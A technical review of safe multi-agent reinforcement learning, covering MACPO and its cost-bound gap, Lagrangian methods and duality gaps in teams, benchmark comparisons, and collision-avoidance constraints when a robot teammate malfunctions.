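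Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) is the best-known of these methods for teams. According to its central theorem, no update lowers the return or pushes an expected cost over its limit. However, the proof of the cost guarantee has a gap, and the updates in the experiments were far larger than the theorem allows.

### Why small changes have predictable effects

The advantage of an action a in state s is

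A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from state s onwards. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so if V(s) is 100 and Q(s, a) for braking is 103, braking has an advantage of 3. In every state, the current policy's actions have an average advantage of zero.

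Advantages link the returns of an old policy π and a new policy π′ exactly:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, and the average is over the states and actions of the new policy, with earlier steps counting more. With γ = 0.99, an average advantage of 0.02 per step raises the return by 2.

The learner has data only from the states that the old policy visited, so it averages over those states rather than the ones the new policy would visit. The result is called the surrogate return. Similar policies visit similar states, so the surrogate is accurate for small policy changes. Halving a small change roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. The same reasoning gives a surrogate cost.

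These methods measure the size of a policy change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a|s)·ln(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)) over all actions. If an agent goes from choosing each of two actions half the time to choosing one of them 55.7% of the time, the divergence is 0.0065. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change.

### The single-agent step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) builds a learning algorithm, CPO, on these surrogates. It first derives an update that subtracts a divergence penalty from the surrogate return and adds a similar penalty to the surrogate cost. The penalties cover the surrogates' worst possible error, so the return never falls, and a policy that starts within the cost limit stays within it. But they would make the steps very small when γ is close to 1, so CPO replaces them with a cap δ on the average divergence.

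This weakens the guarantee. After a CPO update, the expected cost can exceed its limit by up to

√(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,400 times ε. CPO nevertheless works fairly well in practice. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of single-agent planning problems from operations research, CPO and two related methods were the most stable overall, though no algorithm was best at both reward and safety.

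### Dividing the team's advantage among its agents

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to teams with a product policy. All agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, while its teammates affect its later costs by changing the state.

If the agents update at the same time, changes that would each raise the team's return on their own can lower it together. At the doorway, suppose the return is 10 if exactly one robot goes, −30 if they collide and −10 if both wait. If each robot goes with probability one half, the average return is −5. If robot 1 waits and robot 2 keeps its policy, the average is 0, so waiting has an advantage of 5 for robot 1. The same is true for robot 2. If both switch to waiting, the return falls to −10. If robot 1 switches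 first and robot 2 takes this into account, going has an advantage of 10 for robot 2, and the return rises to 10 when robot 2 switches to going.

The total rise of 15 is the sum of the two advantages, 5 and 10. This holds for any number of agents:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

The term for agent h is the expected return with the first h actions fixed, minus the expected return with only the first h − 1 fixed. In the sum of these terms, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last expected return minus the first, which is the joint advantage. The identity holds however the reward depends on the joint action.

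MACPO therefore updates the agents one after another. Later agents can reuse the data from the old joint policy by reweighting it. If robot 1 now waits 60% of the time instead of 50%, each recorded step in which it waited gets a weight of 1.2 in robot 2's update.

### The cost bound, the algorithm and the theorem

For each agent i, Gu and colleagues bound the cost of the new joint policy by

Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) + Lᵢ + νᵢ·(D₁ + … + Dₙ), with νᵢ = 4γ·max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)².

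Lᵢ is the surrogate change in agent i's cost due to its own new policy, Aᵢ is now agent i's cost advantage, and Dₕ is the largest divergence between agent h's old and new policies over all states. The divergences can be summed because agents under a product policy draw their actions independently.

Each iteration of the exact algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute all advantages and penalty coefficients for the current joint policy.
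2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. For the next agent, compute a radius, the largest divergence that keeps the bounds on all other agents' costs within their limits. This takes into account the divergence that earlier agents have already used.
4. Within that radius, choose the policy with the highest surrogate return minus a divergence penalty, subject to the agent's own cost bound. Return to step 3 until every agent has updated.

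The theorem states that if the first joint policy is within all limits, every later one is too, and the return never falls. The proof goes as follows:

1. At a safe start, no cost exceeds its limit, so the first agent's radius is at least zero.
2. An agent that stays within its radius leaves the later agents' cost bounds within their limits, so their radii are also at least zero.
3. Each agent can therefore at least keep its old policy, which has zero divergence.
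4. The old policy has an average advantage of zero whatever the earlier agents now do, so keeping it gives a score of exactly zero. The policy the agent chooses must score at least as high.
5. By the advantage decomposition, the agents' surrogate returns add up to the team's. Their penalties add up to at least the penalty for the whole team. The sum of the scores is therefore a lower bound on the change in return, and since no score is negative, the return cannot fall.
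6. After the last update, all cost bounds are within their limits, so by the cost inequality the true expected costs are too. The new joint policy is then a safe start for the next iteration.

### A gap in the cost bound

The argument for the return is sound, but step 6 relies on a cost inequality that is not true in general. Lᵢ assumes that the other agents still follow their old policies, and the divergence penalty does not always make up for the difference.

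The inequality fails for a parked robot that incurs a cost of 1 whenever another robot hits it. Its own actions don't affect this cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are Lᵢ and νᵢ. The inequality then implies that its expected cost cannot rise, whatever the other robots do. But the cost will rise if another robot learns a shortcut that runs through the parked robot. The proof goes wrong where it applies the identity for returns to an advantage that depends only on agent i's action, because the identity requires the advantage of the joint action.

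When all agents share a cost, each agent counts only its own surrogate change, so three agents could each use up most of the same remaining allowance and together exceed it.

Applying the advantage decomposition to the costs as well closes the gap. The disadvantage is that each agent must then check its teammates' costs as well as its own. For each cost, the agent starts with the old expected cost, adds the surrogate changes and penalties of all agents updated so far, including its own, and keeps the total within the limit. Keeping its old policy adds nothing to the total, so the agent always has a valid choice. After the last agent's update, the total is an upper bound on the new cost, so the theorem holds.

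### How small the proved steps are

With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the penalty coefficient is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. If the expected cost is 1 below its limit and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the team's total divergence can be at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025. Within that limit, a single agent could change the probability of an action from 50% to 50.35% or, if it draws its motor commands from a normal distribution, shift the mean by 0.7% of a standard deviation. Several agents would have to share the same limit.

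In experiments, Gu and colleagues used the same discount factor but allowed each agent an average divergence of 0.0065 in tasks with walking robots and 0.001 in tasks with robot arms. These values are 257 and 40 times the allowance for the whole team, and the theorem limits the largest divergence in any state, which can be higher than the average.

At a divergence of 0.0065, the penalty term is 257. With this discount factor, a cost of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible total cost. The largest cost advantage could also be well above 1, because a robot that gets too close to a wall may incur costs for many steps. A larger advantage would reduce the permitted divergence further.

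### What the deep-learning version gives up

The practical version of MACPO uses neural networks for the policies and departs from the theorem in several ways:

- **Exact advantages.** Other neural networks estimate them from a limited number of recorded steps.
- **Worst-case divergence.** The algorithm limits the average divergence over visited states, so the policy can change a lot in a rarely visited state, such as one just before a crash.
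- **Penalties and radii.** Each agent has the same fixed cap on divergence, with no penalty for surrogate errors and no check on the other agents' limits.
- **Exact solutions.** The algorithm approximates the return and costs by linear functions and the divergence by a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the recorded data show an improvement within the cost limit.
- **A safe start.** Training may begin with a policy that violates the limits. If the algorithm finds no acceptable update, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. Gu and colleagues specify this step only for agents with a single constraint.
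- **Full information.** Each policy uses the agent's own observation instead of the full state.

According to *SafeDiSTL* (2026), practical updates do not guarantee that every run meets the constraint because of sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches. Even the exact algorithm would not guarantee this, because it limits only the average cost.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues also introduced a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which replaces the cost constraint with an adjustable penalty. Each agent maximises its reward advantage minus a multiplier, λ, times its cost advantage. The multiplier rises when the cost is over its limit and falls when the cost is under it, but never goes below zero. For example, an action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2 scores 1 at λ = 1 but −1 at λ = 2, so raising λ makes the action unattractive.

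MAPPO-Lagrangian clips the objective instead of capping the divergence. Once an action has become more than 20% more or less likely than before, moving its probability further in the favoured direction does not increase the objective. This removes the incentive for large changes but does not prevent them. The algorithm is easier to compute than MACPO because it needs no second derivatives. However, the MACPO theorem does not apply to it, since the policy can exceed the cost limit until the multiplier has grown large enough.

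### Benchmarks made of walking robots

No public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed, so Gu and colleagues built two by adding hazards to simulated robots. In each task, several agents control different joints of one robot or of robots that work together. In the "4x2 Ant" task, for example, each of four agents controls two joints of a four-legged robot.

The ant-like robots walk along a corridor and incur a cost of 1 per step when they are within 1.8 m of a wall or have toppled over. The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, incurs the same cost when it is within 9 m of a moving bomb. The robot arms must keep their grippers away from a table or fit a peg into a hole without touching unsafe areas. The limits on total cost are 0.2 for the Ant tasks, 5 for HalfCheetah and 30 for the peg task.

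Gu and colleagues ran each algorithm five times and compared two constrained learners (MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian) with three unconstrained ones (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO). Both constrained learners quickly cut the cost to almost zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while the unconstrained ones largely violated the limits. MACPO reduced the cost more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward and outperformed even the unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither constrained learner beat HAPPO's reward on any task.

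These results show that the approximations can work well on average, but they are weak evidence about collisions between separate robots. In the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks, the agents are parts of the same body, so anything that endangers one agent also endangers the others, and a situation like the parked robot's cannot occur.

### Using only nearby agents' information

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train with value networks that take the whole team's state as input, which becomes impractical as teams grow. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Scal-MAPPO-L, in which each agent uses only the states of agents at most κ links away in a network.

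The method assumes that agents influence each other less the farther apart they are. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) used an exponential version of this assumption, in which ignoring agents more than κ links away causes an error of at most cρ^(κ+1), with constants c and ρ < 1. If influence halves with each link, ρ = 0.5 and the error at κ = 3 is at most about 6% of c. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) makes a similar assumption about the dynamics and also requires each agent's policy to react only weakly to distant agents.

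Zhang and colleagues bound the error from ignoring distant agents and combine this bound with the trust-region bounds. They prove that, with sequential updates, policies that ignore distant agents can still improve the return and meet the constraints. In their experiments, Scal-MAPPO-L improved considerably from κ = 3 upwards, and they report that it then approached or outperformed MAPPO-Lagrangian in some tasks. One of these was the Ant task with four agents. In any connected network of four agents, each agent can reach all the others within three links, so this result does not show that distant agents can be ignored.

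The assumption fails when disturbances spread. *Transformer-based Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning For Networked Systems With Long-range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) gives cascading power failures and epidemics as examples. Emergency braking in a dense queue of vehicles could have the same effect, because each vehicle that brakes forces the next to brake. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* derives a weaker condition that accounts for how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the state. A team of vehicles that reacts gently may therefore meet this condition in cases where a team that brakes hard does not.

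*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) also uses local observations. Its agents use a message-passing network that accepts information from a varying number of neighbours, which suits teams that change in size.

### Successors and recent benchmark results

Several later methods change the policy update. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids second derivatives and gives an approximate upper bound on the worst constraint violation. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO (2025), a single-agent successor to CPO that accounts for the cost limit when measuring the size of a policy change. This makes its updates more conservative near the limit.

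*TRIDENT* (2026) keeps MACPO's sequential updates but requires each one to bring the policy closer to the safe set. It criticises multiplier methods because their multipliers oscillate during training, when the policy can take unsafe actions. It also objects that MACPO keeps its previous policy, even an unsafe one, when no policy within reach meets all constraints. But with a single constraint, MACPO takes a recovery step in this situation.

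*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) adds communication to a multiplier method. Each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard with its position, its intended movement and a signal for whether it will give way. Other agents can read up to three of these messages before they act. The method has no safety theorem.

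Patel and Truong compared five algorithms on seven tasks, with three training runs of 3 million steps each. The cost limit was an average of 25 per run. Each cell in the table lists the final return, then the final cost.

| Task | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO | HAPPO, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 657 / 0.5 | 1,882 / 1.1 | 2,018 / 15 | 2,878 / 532 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 1,159 / 25.3 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,829 / 8.9 | 3,249 / 740 |
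| Ant, 2 agents | 378 / 0.5 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 1,330 / 14 | 2,041 / 428 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 459 / 1.5 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 1,308 / 11 | 1,966 / 445 |
| Multi-goal, level 1 | −0.1 / 76 | 1.9 / 56 | 2.6 / 79 | 8.8 / 47 |
| Multi-goal, level 2 | −0.1 / 59 | 1.2 / 76 | 1.1 / 71 | 3.7 / 87 |

In the first four tasks, where the robots had to move at a target speed, MACPO earned far less reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both usually left most of the permitted cost unused, so they gave up reward without needing to. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, a likely reason is that its multiplier started at 0.78 and had a step size of 0.00001, one fiftieth of Co2PO's. The multiplier may have acted almost like a fixed penalty.

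Co2PO's best policy within the cost limit earned about 7% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian's in each of these four tasks. The gain seems to come from the blackboard rather than from the two algorithms' different learning rates. Without the blackboard, Co2PO's best returns were 1,907 on the two-agent HalfCheetah and 1,365 on the four-agent Ant, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Making every agent post at every step did not help.

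Co2PO was much less safe during training. Its average cost peaked at 126 to 154 in these tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never rose above 4. Between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's test runs exceeded the limit. Co2PO is therefore suitable for training a team in a simulator but not on real machines.

In the multi-goal tasks, robots must reach goals in a shared space, which is closer to what drones or warehouse robots do. The easiest level does not test safety, because no algorithm incurred any costs there. At the two harder levels, all five algorithms, including MACPO, exceeded the cost limit in every test run. At level 1, unconstrained HAPPO had the highest return and the lowest average cost, although the difference in cost between it and MAPPO-Lagrangian could be due to chance.

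## Penalty multipliers and the duality gap in teams

MAPPO-Lagrangian, from the previous section, turns a cost limit into an adjustable penalty, as do most constrained learners for teams. For a single agent, the penalized problem in principle has the same optimal value as the constrained one. But a team whose agents choose independently can end up alternating forever between a policy that breaks the limit and one that gets no reward.

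### From a limit to a price

Let J(π) be the return of a policy, C(π) its expected cost and d the limit on that cost. The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on each unit of cost and works with

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

It repeats two steps:

1. With λ fixed, find the policy with the highest L. This is an ordinary learning problem without constraints, in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost.
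2. Raise or lower λ as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, depending on whether the policy's cost is above or below the limit.

For any nonnegative multiplier, the maximum of L over all policies is at least the best return J within the limit, because every policy that meets the limit has L ≥ J. The dual value is the smallest of these maxima over all nonnegative multipliers, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best return within the limit.

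Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both linear in this measure. The set of occupation measures is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose measure is the average of theirs. If one policy has a return of 0 at cost 0 and another has a return of 1 at cost 1, some policy has a return of 0.5 at cost 0.5. The best return, plotted against the cost limit, is therefore a concave curve. At any cost limit, a straight line can touch this curve without falling below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the penalty multiplier that makes the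 gap zero.

### A game in which no price works

Two robots each decide whether to lift a crate or leave it. Lifting it together strains their motors, and the expected strain must not exceed 0.5.

| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 1 | 1 |
| Neither lifts | 0 | 0 |
| Only one lifts | −1 | 0 |

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this game, with 3 added to every reward, to show that teams can have a duality gap.

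If the robots lift independently with probabilities p and q, their expected cost is pq and their return is

pq − p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = 3pq − p − q.

For a given cost pq, the sum p + q is smallest when p = q, so the robots should lift equally often. The limit then allows p² = 0.5, or p = 0.707, which gives a return of 1.5 − 1.414 = 0.086.

The dual value is the minimum over λ of the highest L that any joint action achieves. L is 1 − 0.5λ if both robots lift, 0.5λ if neither does, and less than 0.5λ if only one does. The larger of the first two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. The dual value is therefore 0.5, and the gap is 0.414. A team can attain the dual value by tossing one coin for both robots, with both lifting on heads and neither on tails. This gives an expected reward of 0.5 at an expected cost of 0.5.

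The gap depends on the limit:

| Cost limit | Best return with independent choices | Best return with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the agents share a coin, their returns lie on a straight line, as the single-agent proof requires. When they choose independently, their returns fall below that line, and any straight line that touches the curve of these returns at a limit of 0.5 cuts through it elsewhere.

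### Why independent choices break the proof

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traced the gap to the equation that defines a product policy, in which the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. This equation is quadratic, and the average of two policies that satisfy it can violate it. For example, two robots satisfy it if both always lift or if neither ever lifts. In the average of those two policies, each robot lifts half the time, but they lift together with probability 0.5 instead of the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that the equation requires. The set of occupation measures is therefore not convex. Chen and colleagues note that no known algorithm solves optimisation problems of this kind in polynomial time.

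When the penalty multiplier is fixed, the team's problem is unconstrained and always has a deterministic optimal joint policy. Independent agents can carry out such a policy, so their dual value is the same as a central controller's. A central controller counts as a single agent and has no duality gap, so its dual value is the best return any joint policy can achieve within the constraints. Independent agents therefore have a duality gap exactly when shared randomness would increase their best return, and the gap equals that increase.

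In their example, two robots each choose one of two sites and earn a reward when they choose the same one. They must meet at each site at least a sixteenth of the time. They can meet every time if they base their choices on a shared coin flip, but at most five eighths of the time if they choose independently.

### What happens at the critical price

In the crate game at λ = 1, lifting together and leaving the crate both have a penalized reward of 0. The best independent policy has a penalized reward of 0.086 − 0.5 = −0.414, so the method never selects it. Suppose λ starts at 0.95 and each update adds 0.2 times the excess cost. Both robots lift, which puts the cost 0.5 over the limit and raises λ to 1.05. Then neither lifts, which puts the cost 0.5 under the limit and returns λ to 0.95, so the cycle repeats forever.

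A single agent can alternate in the same way between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an action with zero reward and zero cost. But at λ = 1, choosing each action half the time is also optimal for that agent, so a better search could find that policy. In the crate game, no value of λ makes a useful independent policy optimal.

Averaging the policies from the run helps only if the robots coordinate. If the team picks one of these policies at random and both robots follow it, the result is the shared coin, with a return of 0.5. If each robot instead averages its own probabilities, each lifts half the time, independently of the other, and the return is −0.25.

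Chen and colleagues prove that the expected return of such a random pick becomes at least as high as that of the best product policy. They also claim, incorrectly, that its constraint violation, weighted by the largest multipliers the algorithm permits, falls to at most twice the duality gap. The proof of this claim needs one fixed comparison multiplier for the whole run but uses a different one for each policy. In their two-site example, the method alternates between always meeting at one site and always meeting at the other, so it always violates one requirement. The weighted violation stays at 1.8 or more, while twice the gap is 1.5. With a fixed multiplier, the argument bounds only the average outcome of the run, in which cautious policies offset unsafe ones.

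Other convergence theorems give weaker guarantees. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), each agent keeps its own estimates of the team's multipliers and policies, and the paper proves convergence to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum. In the crate game, the best independent policy satisfies these conditions with a multiplier of 1.59, but so does never lifting, with a multiplier of zero. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the duality gap persists even when policies are restricted to those with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks.

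### Giving the team a shared coin

*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) prove that the duality gap is zero for teams whose members see only part of the state. Both proofs rely on a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies. Khan and Subramanian (2025) write in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* that earlier results show such teams generally need joint randomisation for a zero gap.

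Khan and Subramanian also work out which kinds of randomness are interchangeable. Agents that randomise independently do equally well whether each draws a whole policy before the run or an action at every step, but neither method can replace shared randomness. If the number of possible observations is finite, one shared draw before the run is as good as a coordinator who randomises at every step using the information all agents have in common. Engineers could therefore load the same random number into every robot before it starts, and the robots would need no further messages to stay coordinated.

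Shared randomness closes the duality gap but doesn't make individual runs safer. In the crate game, half of all runs still have a constraint cost of 1, twice the limit. This may be acceptable for motor wear, but not for collisions. Agents that see the full state don't need the coin for a hard constraint, as explained in the section on safety filters.

### Learning without a price

A primal method changes the policy directly, without a multiplier. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the team first estimates its safety scores. If a score misses its requirement by more than a set tolerance, every agent changes its policy to improve that score. Otherwise, they all change their policies to raise the return. The duality gap does not affect this method, although a different gap does.

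All agents update at the same time, each using its own advantage, so the method works well only if these individual advantages roughly add up to the joint advantage. At the doorway in the previous section, the two robots' advantages for waiting add up to 10, but the return falls by 5 if both wait, a difference of 15. The advantage gap is the largest such difference over all states, actions and policies, so here it is at least 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return and the constraint violation both shrink with training, down to an error proportional to the advantage gap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, that division multiplies the gap by 10,000, so the theorem is informative only if the individual advantages almost add up to the joint advantage.

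Neither method is always better. In the two-site example, the primal method came close to the best independent policy from all five starting points tested, and met both requirements after about 2,500 updates. In a second example, the robots earn a reward only for meeting at site A, but must meet, at either site, at least 90% of the time. The multiplier method immediately sends both to A. The primal method fails if one robot initially chooses A exactly as often as the other chooses B. Each then shifts by the same amount towards the site the other prefers, so they never meet more than half the time.

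### Improving one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues have the agents take turns updating their policies. Their method covers constrained Markov potential games, in which agents may have different rewards but share one function, called the potential. When a single agent changes its policy, the potential changes by as much as that agent's return. In a cooperative team, the potential is the team's return.

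The team starts from a joint policy that meets the expected-cost limits. In each round, every agent computes its best policy within the limits while the others keep theirs fixed, and only the agent with the largest gain switches. Each agent solves a single-agent problem, which has no duality gap. The process stops when no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone, so the result is an approximate Nash policy. With n agents, runs of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this takes at most 2nH/ε rounds, because each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2 and the potential can rise by at most nH. Every joint policy along the way meets the limits.

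If the agents don't know the dynamics, the number of samples they need grows as 1/ε³ with a simulator they can start in any state, and as 1/ε⁵ if they must explore safely in the real system. Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as much data with the simulator and 32 times as much in the real system. Safe exploration also requires that each agent always has a policy that meets the limit with a margin.

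A Nash policy may have a much lower return than the team's best policy. If neither robot lifts in the crate game, a robot that starts lifting alone loses reward, so the method stops at once with a return of 0. The same happens if the limit rises to 0.9, although independent robots could then earn 0.80. At the original limit, a Nash policy can have any return from 0 to 0.086, and one in which each robot lifts a third of the time has a return of −0.33.

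Alatur and colleagues tested the method on a grid where two agents walked to the same target and were allowed at most 0.1 collisions per run on average. The agents started with a policy under which they never collided, and ended with a collision rate close to the limit. They collided in every run when they followed one solution to the dual problem.

### Equilibria under shared state constraints

For vehicles that must stay apart at every step, the corresponding solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. *PDO-Split* (2026) defines this as a set of control strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy while still meeting the shared constraints. According to the paper, such equilibria are hard to compute in general because each agent's optimal control problem depends on all the others.

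*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves convergence for one class of these games. Classical results require the set of permitted joint strategies to be convex, so they don't cover the crate game. In that game, lifting probabilities of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are both within the limit, but their average, (0.75, 0.75), has a cost of 0.56, which exceeds it. Jordan and Kamgarpour require only that each player's permitted strategies form a convex set when the other players' strategies are fixed, and that the boundary of the permitted set meets a further condition.

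Their algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier to each player's objective, which falls towards minus infinity as the remaining margin shrinks to zero. All players then follow the gradients of their own objectives at the same time, without exchanging messages. In potential games, they come within ε of an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε³. The starting point determines which equilibrium they reach. In the crate game with a weak barrier, robots that each start by lifting 40% of the time end up lifting nearly 70.7% of the time, while robots that start at 30% stop lifting.

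The theorem requires exact slopes and a permitted starting point, and finding such a point is NP-hard in general. It also covers only static games, in which each player makes one choice and no state evolves. Even if each vehicle chose its whole trajectory at once, collision avoidance would usually violate the convexity condition, because the permitted positions surround the other vehicle. Fixed separating lines, like those of Zhu and colleagues in the section on learned dynamics, would restore convexity but somewhat restrict how the vehicles can move.

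### Multipliers that keep moving

Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the cycling deliberately. Their robots must patrol more regions than there are robots, and each region needs a robot present for a set share of the time. In the simplest case, one robot must split its time equally between two regions. If the multipliers are equal, staying in one region scores as well as alternating, so the optimal multipliers don't ensure that the robot moves between them. If the multipliers differ, the robot goes only to the region with the higher one.

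The solution is to train policies that take the multipliers as an input and to keep updating the multipliers after deployment. A neglected region's multiplier rises until a robot goes there, then falls. The same approach would work in the crate game if the robots played it repeatedly and the limit applied to the average over time. The multiplier would repeatedly rise above and fall below 1, both robots would observe it, and they would lift together every other round. The changing multiplier would replace the shared coin and bring the average return to 0.5.

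Agorio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the long-run coverage of each of M regions falls short of its requirement by at most √(αM), where the constant α sets how quickly the past loses its effect on the multipliers. For six regions and α = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.08. A small α is possible only if the multipliers change slowly and the robots share information well. The requirements must also leave the equivalent of one robot spare, so five robots can be required to cover each of six regions at most two thirds of the time. The guarantee holds for every run, which is stronger than a constraint on expected cost, but it applies only to long-run averages. There is no guarantee on return, because the method sets the objective to zero and is designed only to meet the requirements. In simulations, five robots met the requirements for six regions in all runs.

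*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) combines changing multipliers with an objective, for agents that share only a resource limit. No agent's action affects another's state, and all rewards and costs are sums of individual ones. The duality gap is then zero even for independent agents, because each agent can reach a convex set of outcomes and the sum of convex sets is convex. The crate game falls outside this class because the penalty for lifting alone depends on the combination of actions.

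Each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier, adjusts it by comparing its consumption with an equal share of the limit, and then moves it towards its neighbours' average. In simulations, buildings with solar panels and batteries had to keep their average use of the power grid at or below 27% of peak demand. Without the averaging step, the buildings stayed below the limit only by postponing part of their demand indefinitely. The two buildings with twice the demand of the others needed more than an equal share, and their multipliers rose to the maximum. With averaging, the multipliers converged and the buildings met both the limit and their demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's.

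Of 414 policies trained with different fixed pairs of multipliers, only 7 met both requirements. The bound on the violation shrinks as neighbours exchange their multipliers more often. The method scaled to 1,000 agents, but Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that their assumptions exclude many multi-robot problems. A fleet of delivery robots could use the method to share a limited number of chargers, but not to avoid collisions.

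## Faulty teammates, lost messages and attacks

Most of the team safety proofs described so far assume that every agent runs the agreed controller on correct and timely information. At the junction, car 1 is safe only if car 2 waits. The separating lines that let vehicles plan independently work only if the vehicles' clocks are synchronized. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a survey of resilient multi-robot systems, notes that barrier methods generally assume perfect knowledge of how other agents move and behave. If a motor fails or a message arrives late, the proof no longer covers any agent, even those still working correctly.

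### When one agent ignores its half

Suppose two agents on a line are h = 0.4 m apart and each sets its speed directly. With α = 1 per second, the barrier condition lets the gap shrink at up to αh = 0.4 m/s. If the agents split the constraint equally, each may approach the other at up to 0.2 m/s. Agent 1 then malfunctions and drives toward agent 2 at 2 m/s.

| What agent 2 does | Rate of change of the gap | Result |
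|---|---|---|
| Approaches as fast as its half permits | −2 − 0.5h | contact after 0.19 s |
| Stands still | −2 m/s | contact after 0.20 s |
| Backs away at 1.5 m/s | −0.5 m/s | contact after 0.8 s |
| Takes full responsibility and backs away at 2 − αh | −h | 15 cm left after 1 s, no contact |
| Backs away at 2 m/s | 0 | gap stays at 0.4 m |

In the first three rows, agent 2 meets its half of the constraint and is hit anyway. In the last two, it meets the whole constraint by itself, which requires a top speed of 2 m/s and enough free space behind it (6 m to hold the gap for three seconds). If a wall or another robot is behind it, agent 2 may have no permitted action.

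An agent that cannot tell which of its neighbours are faulty has to take full responsibility for avoiding collisions with all of them. If a neighbour might approach at up to w, the agent must back away whenever the gap is below w/α, as with the drift bound in the section on learned dynamics. This distance is 2 m for w = 2 m/s and α = 1 per second. Two healthy agents that distrust each other would therefore back away until they were 2 m apart, although they could have worked safely at 0.4 m. On a warehouse floor, five times the spacing means about 25 times the area per robot. In a narrow aisle, a robot with neighbours less than 2 m away on both sides has no permitted action.

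A larger α reduces the distance, to 0.4 m at α = 5 per second, but the agent then reacts only at the last moment. The other way to reduce the distance is to justify a smaller w. If the neighbour never approaches faster than 0.5 m/s, the agent has to back away only within 0.5 m. Motors set such a speed limit for machines, but a limit for people has to come from data.

### Bounding what human drivers will do

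Conformal prediction turns a record of past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. The designer collects n errors that the predictor made on data it was not trained on, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 errors and ε = 5%, this is the 95th. The next error exceeds this bound with probability at most ε, whatever the distribution of errors and however poor the predictor, although a poor predictor makes the bound wider.

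The proof requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it lands above the 95th smallest old error at most 5% of the time. Exchangeability fails if conditions change after the designer collects the data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms as possible causes.

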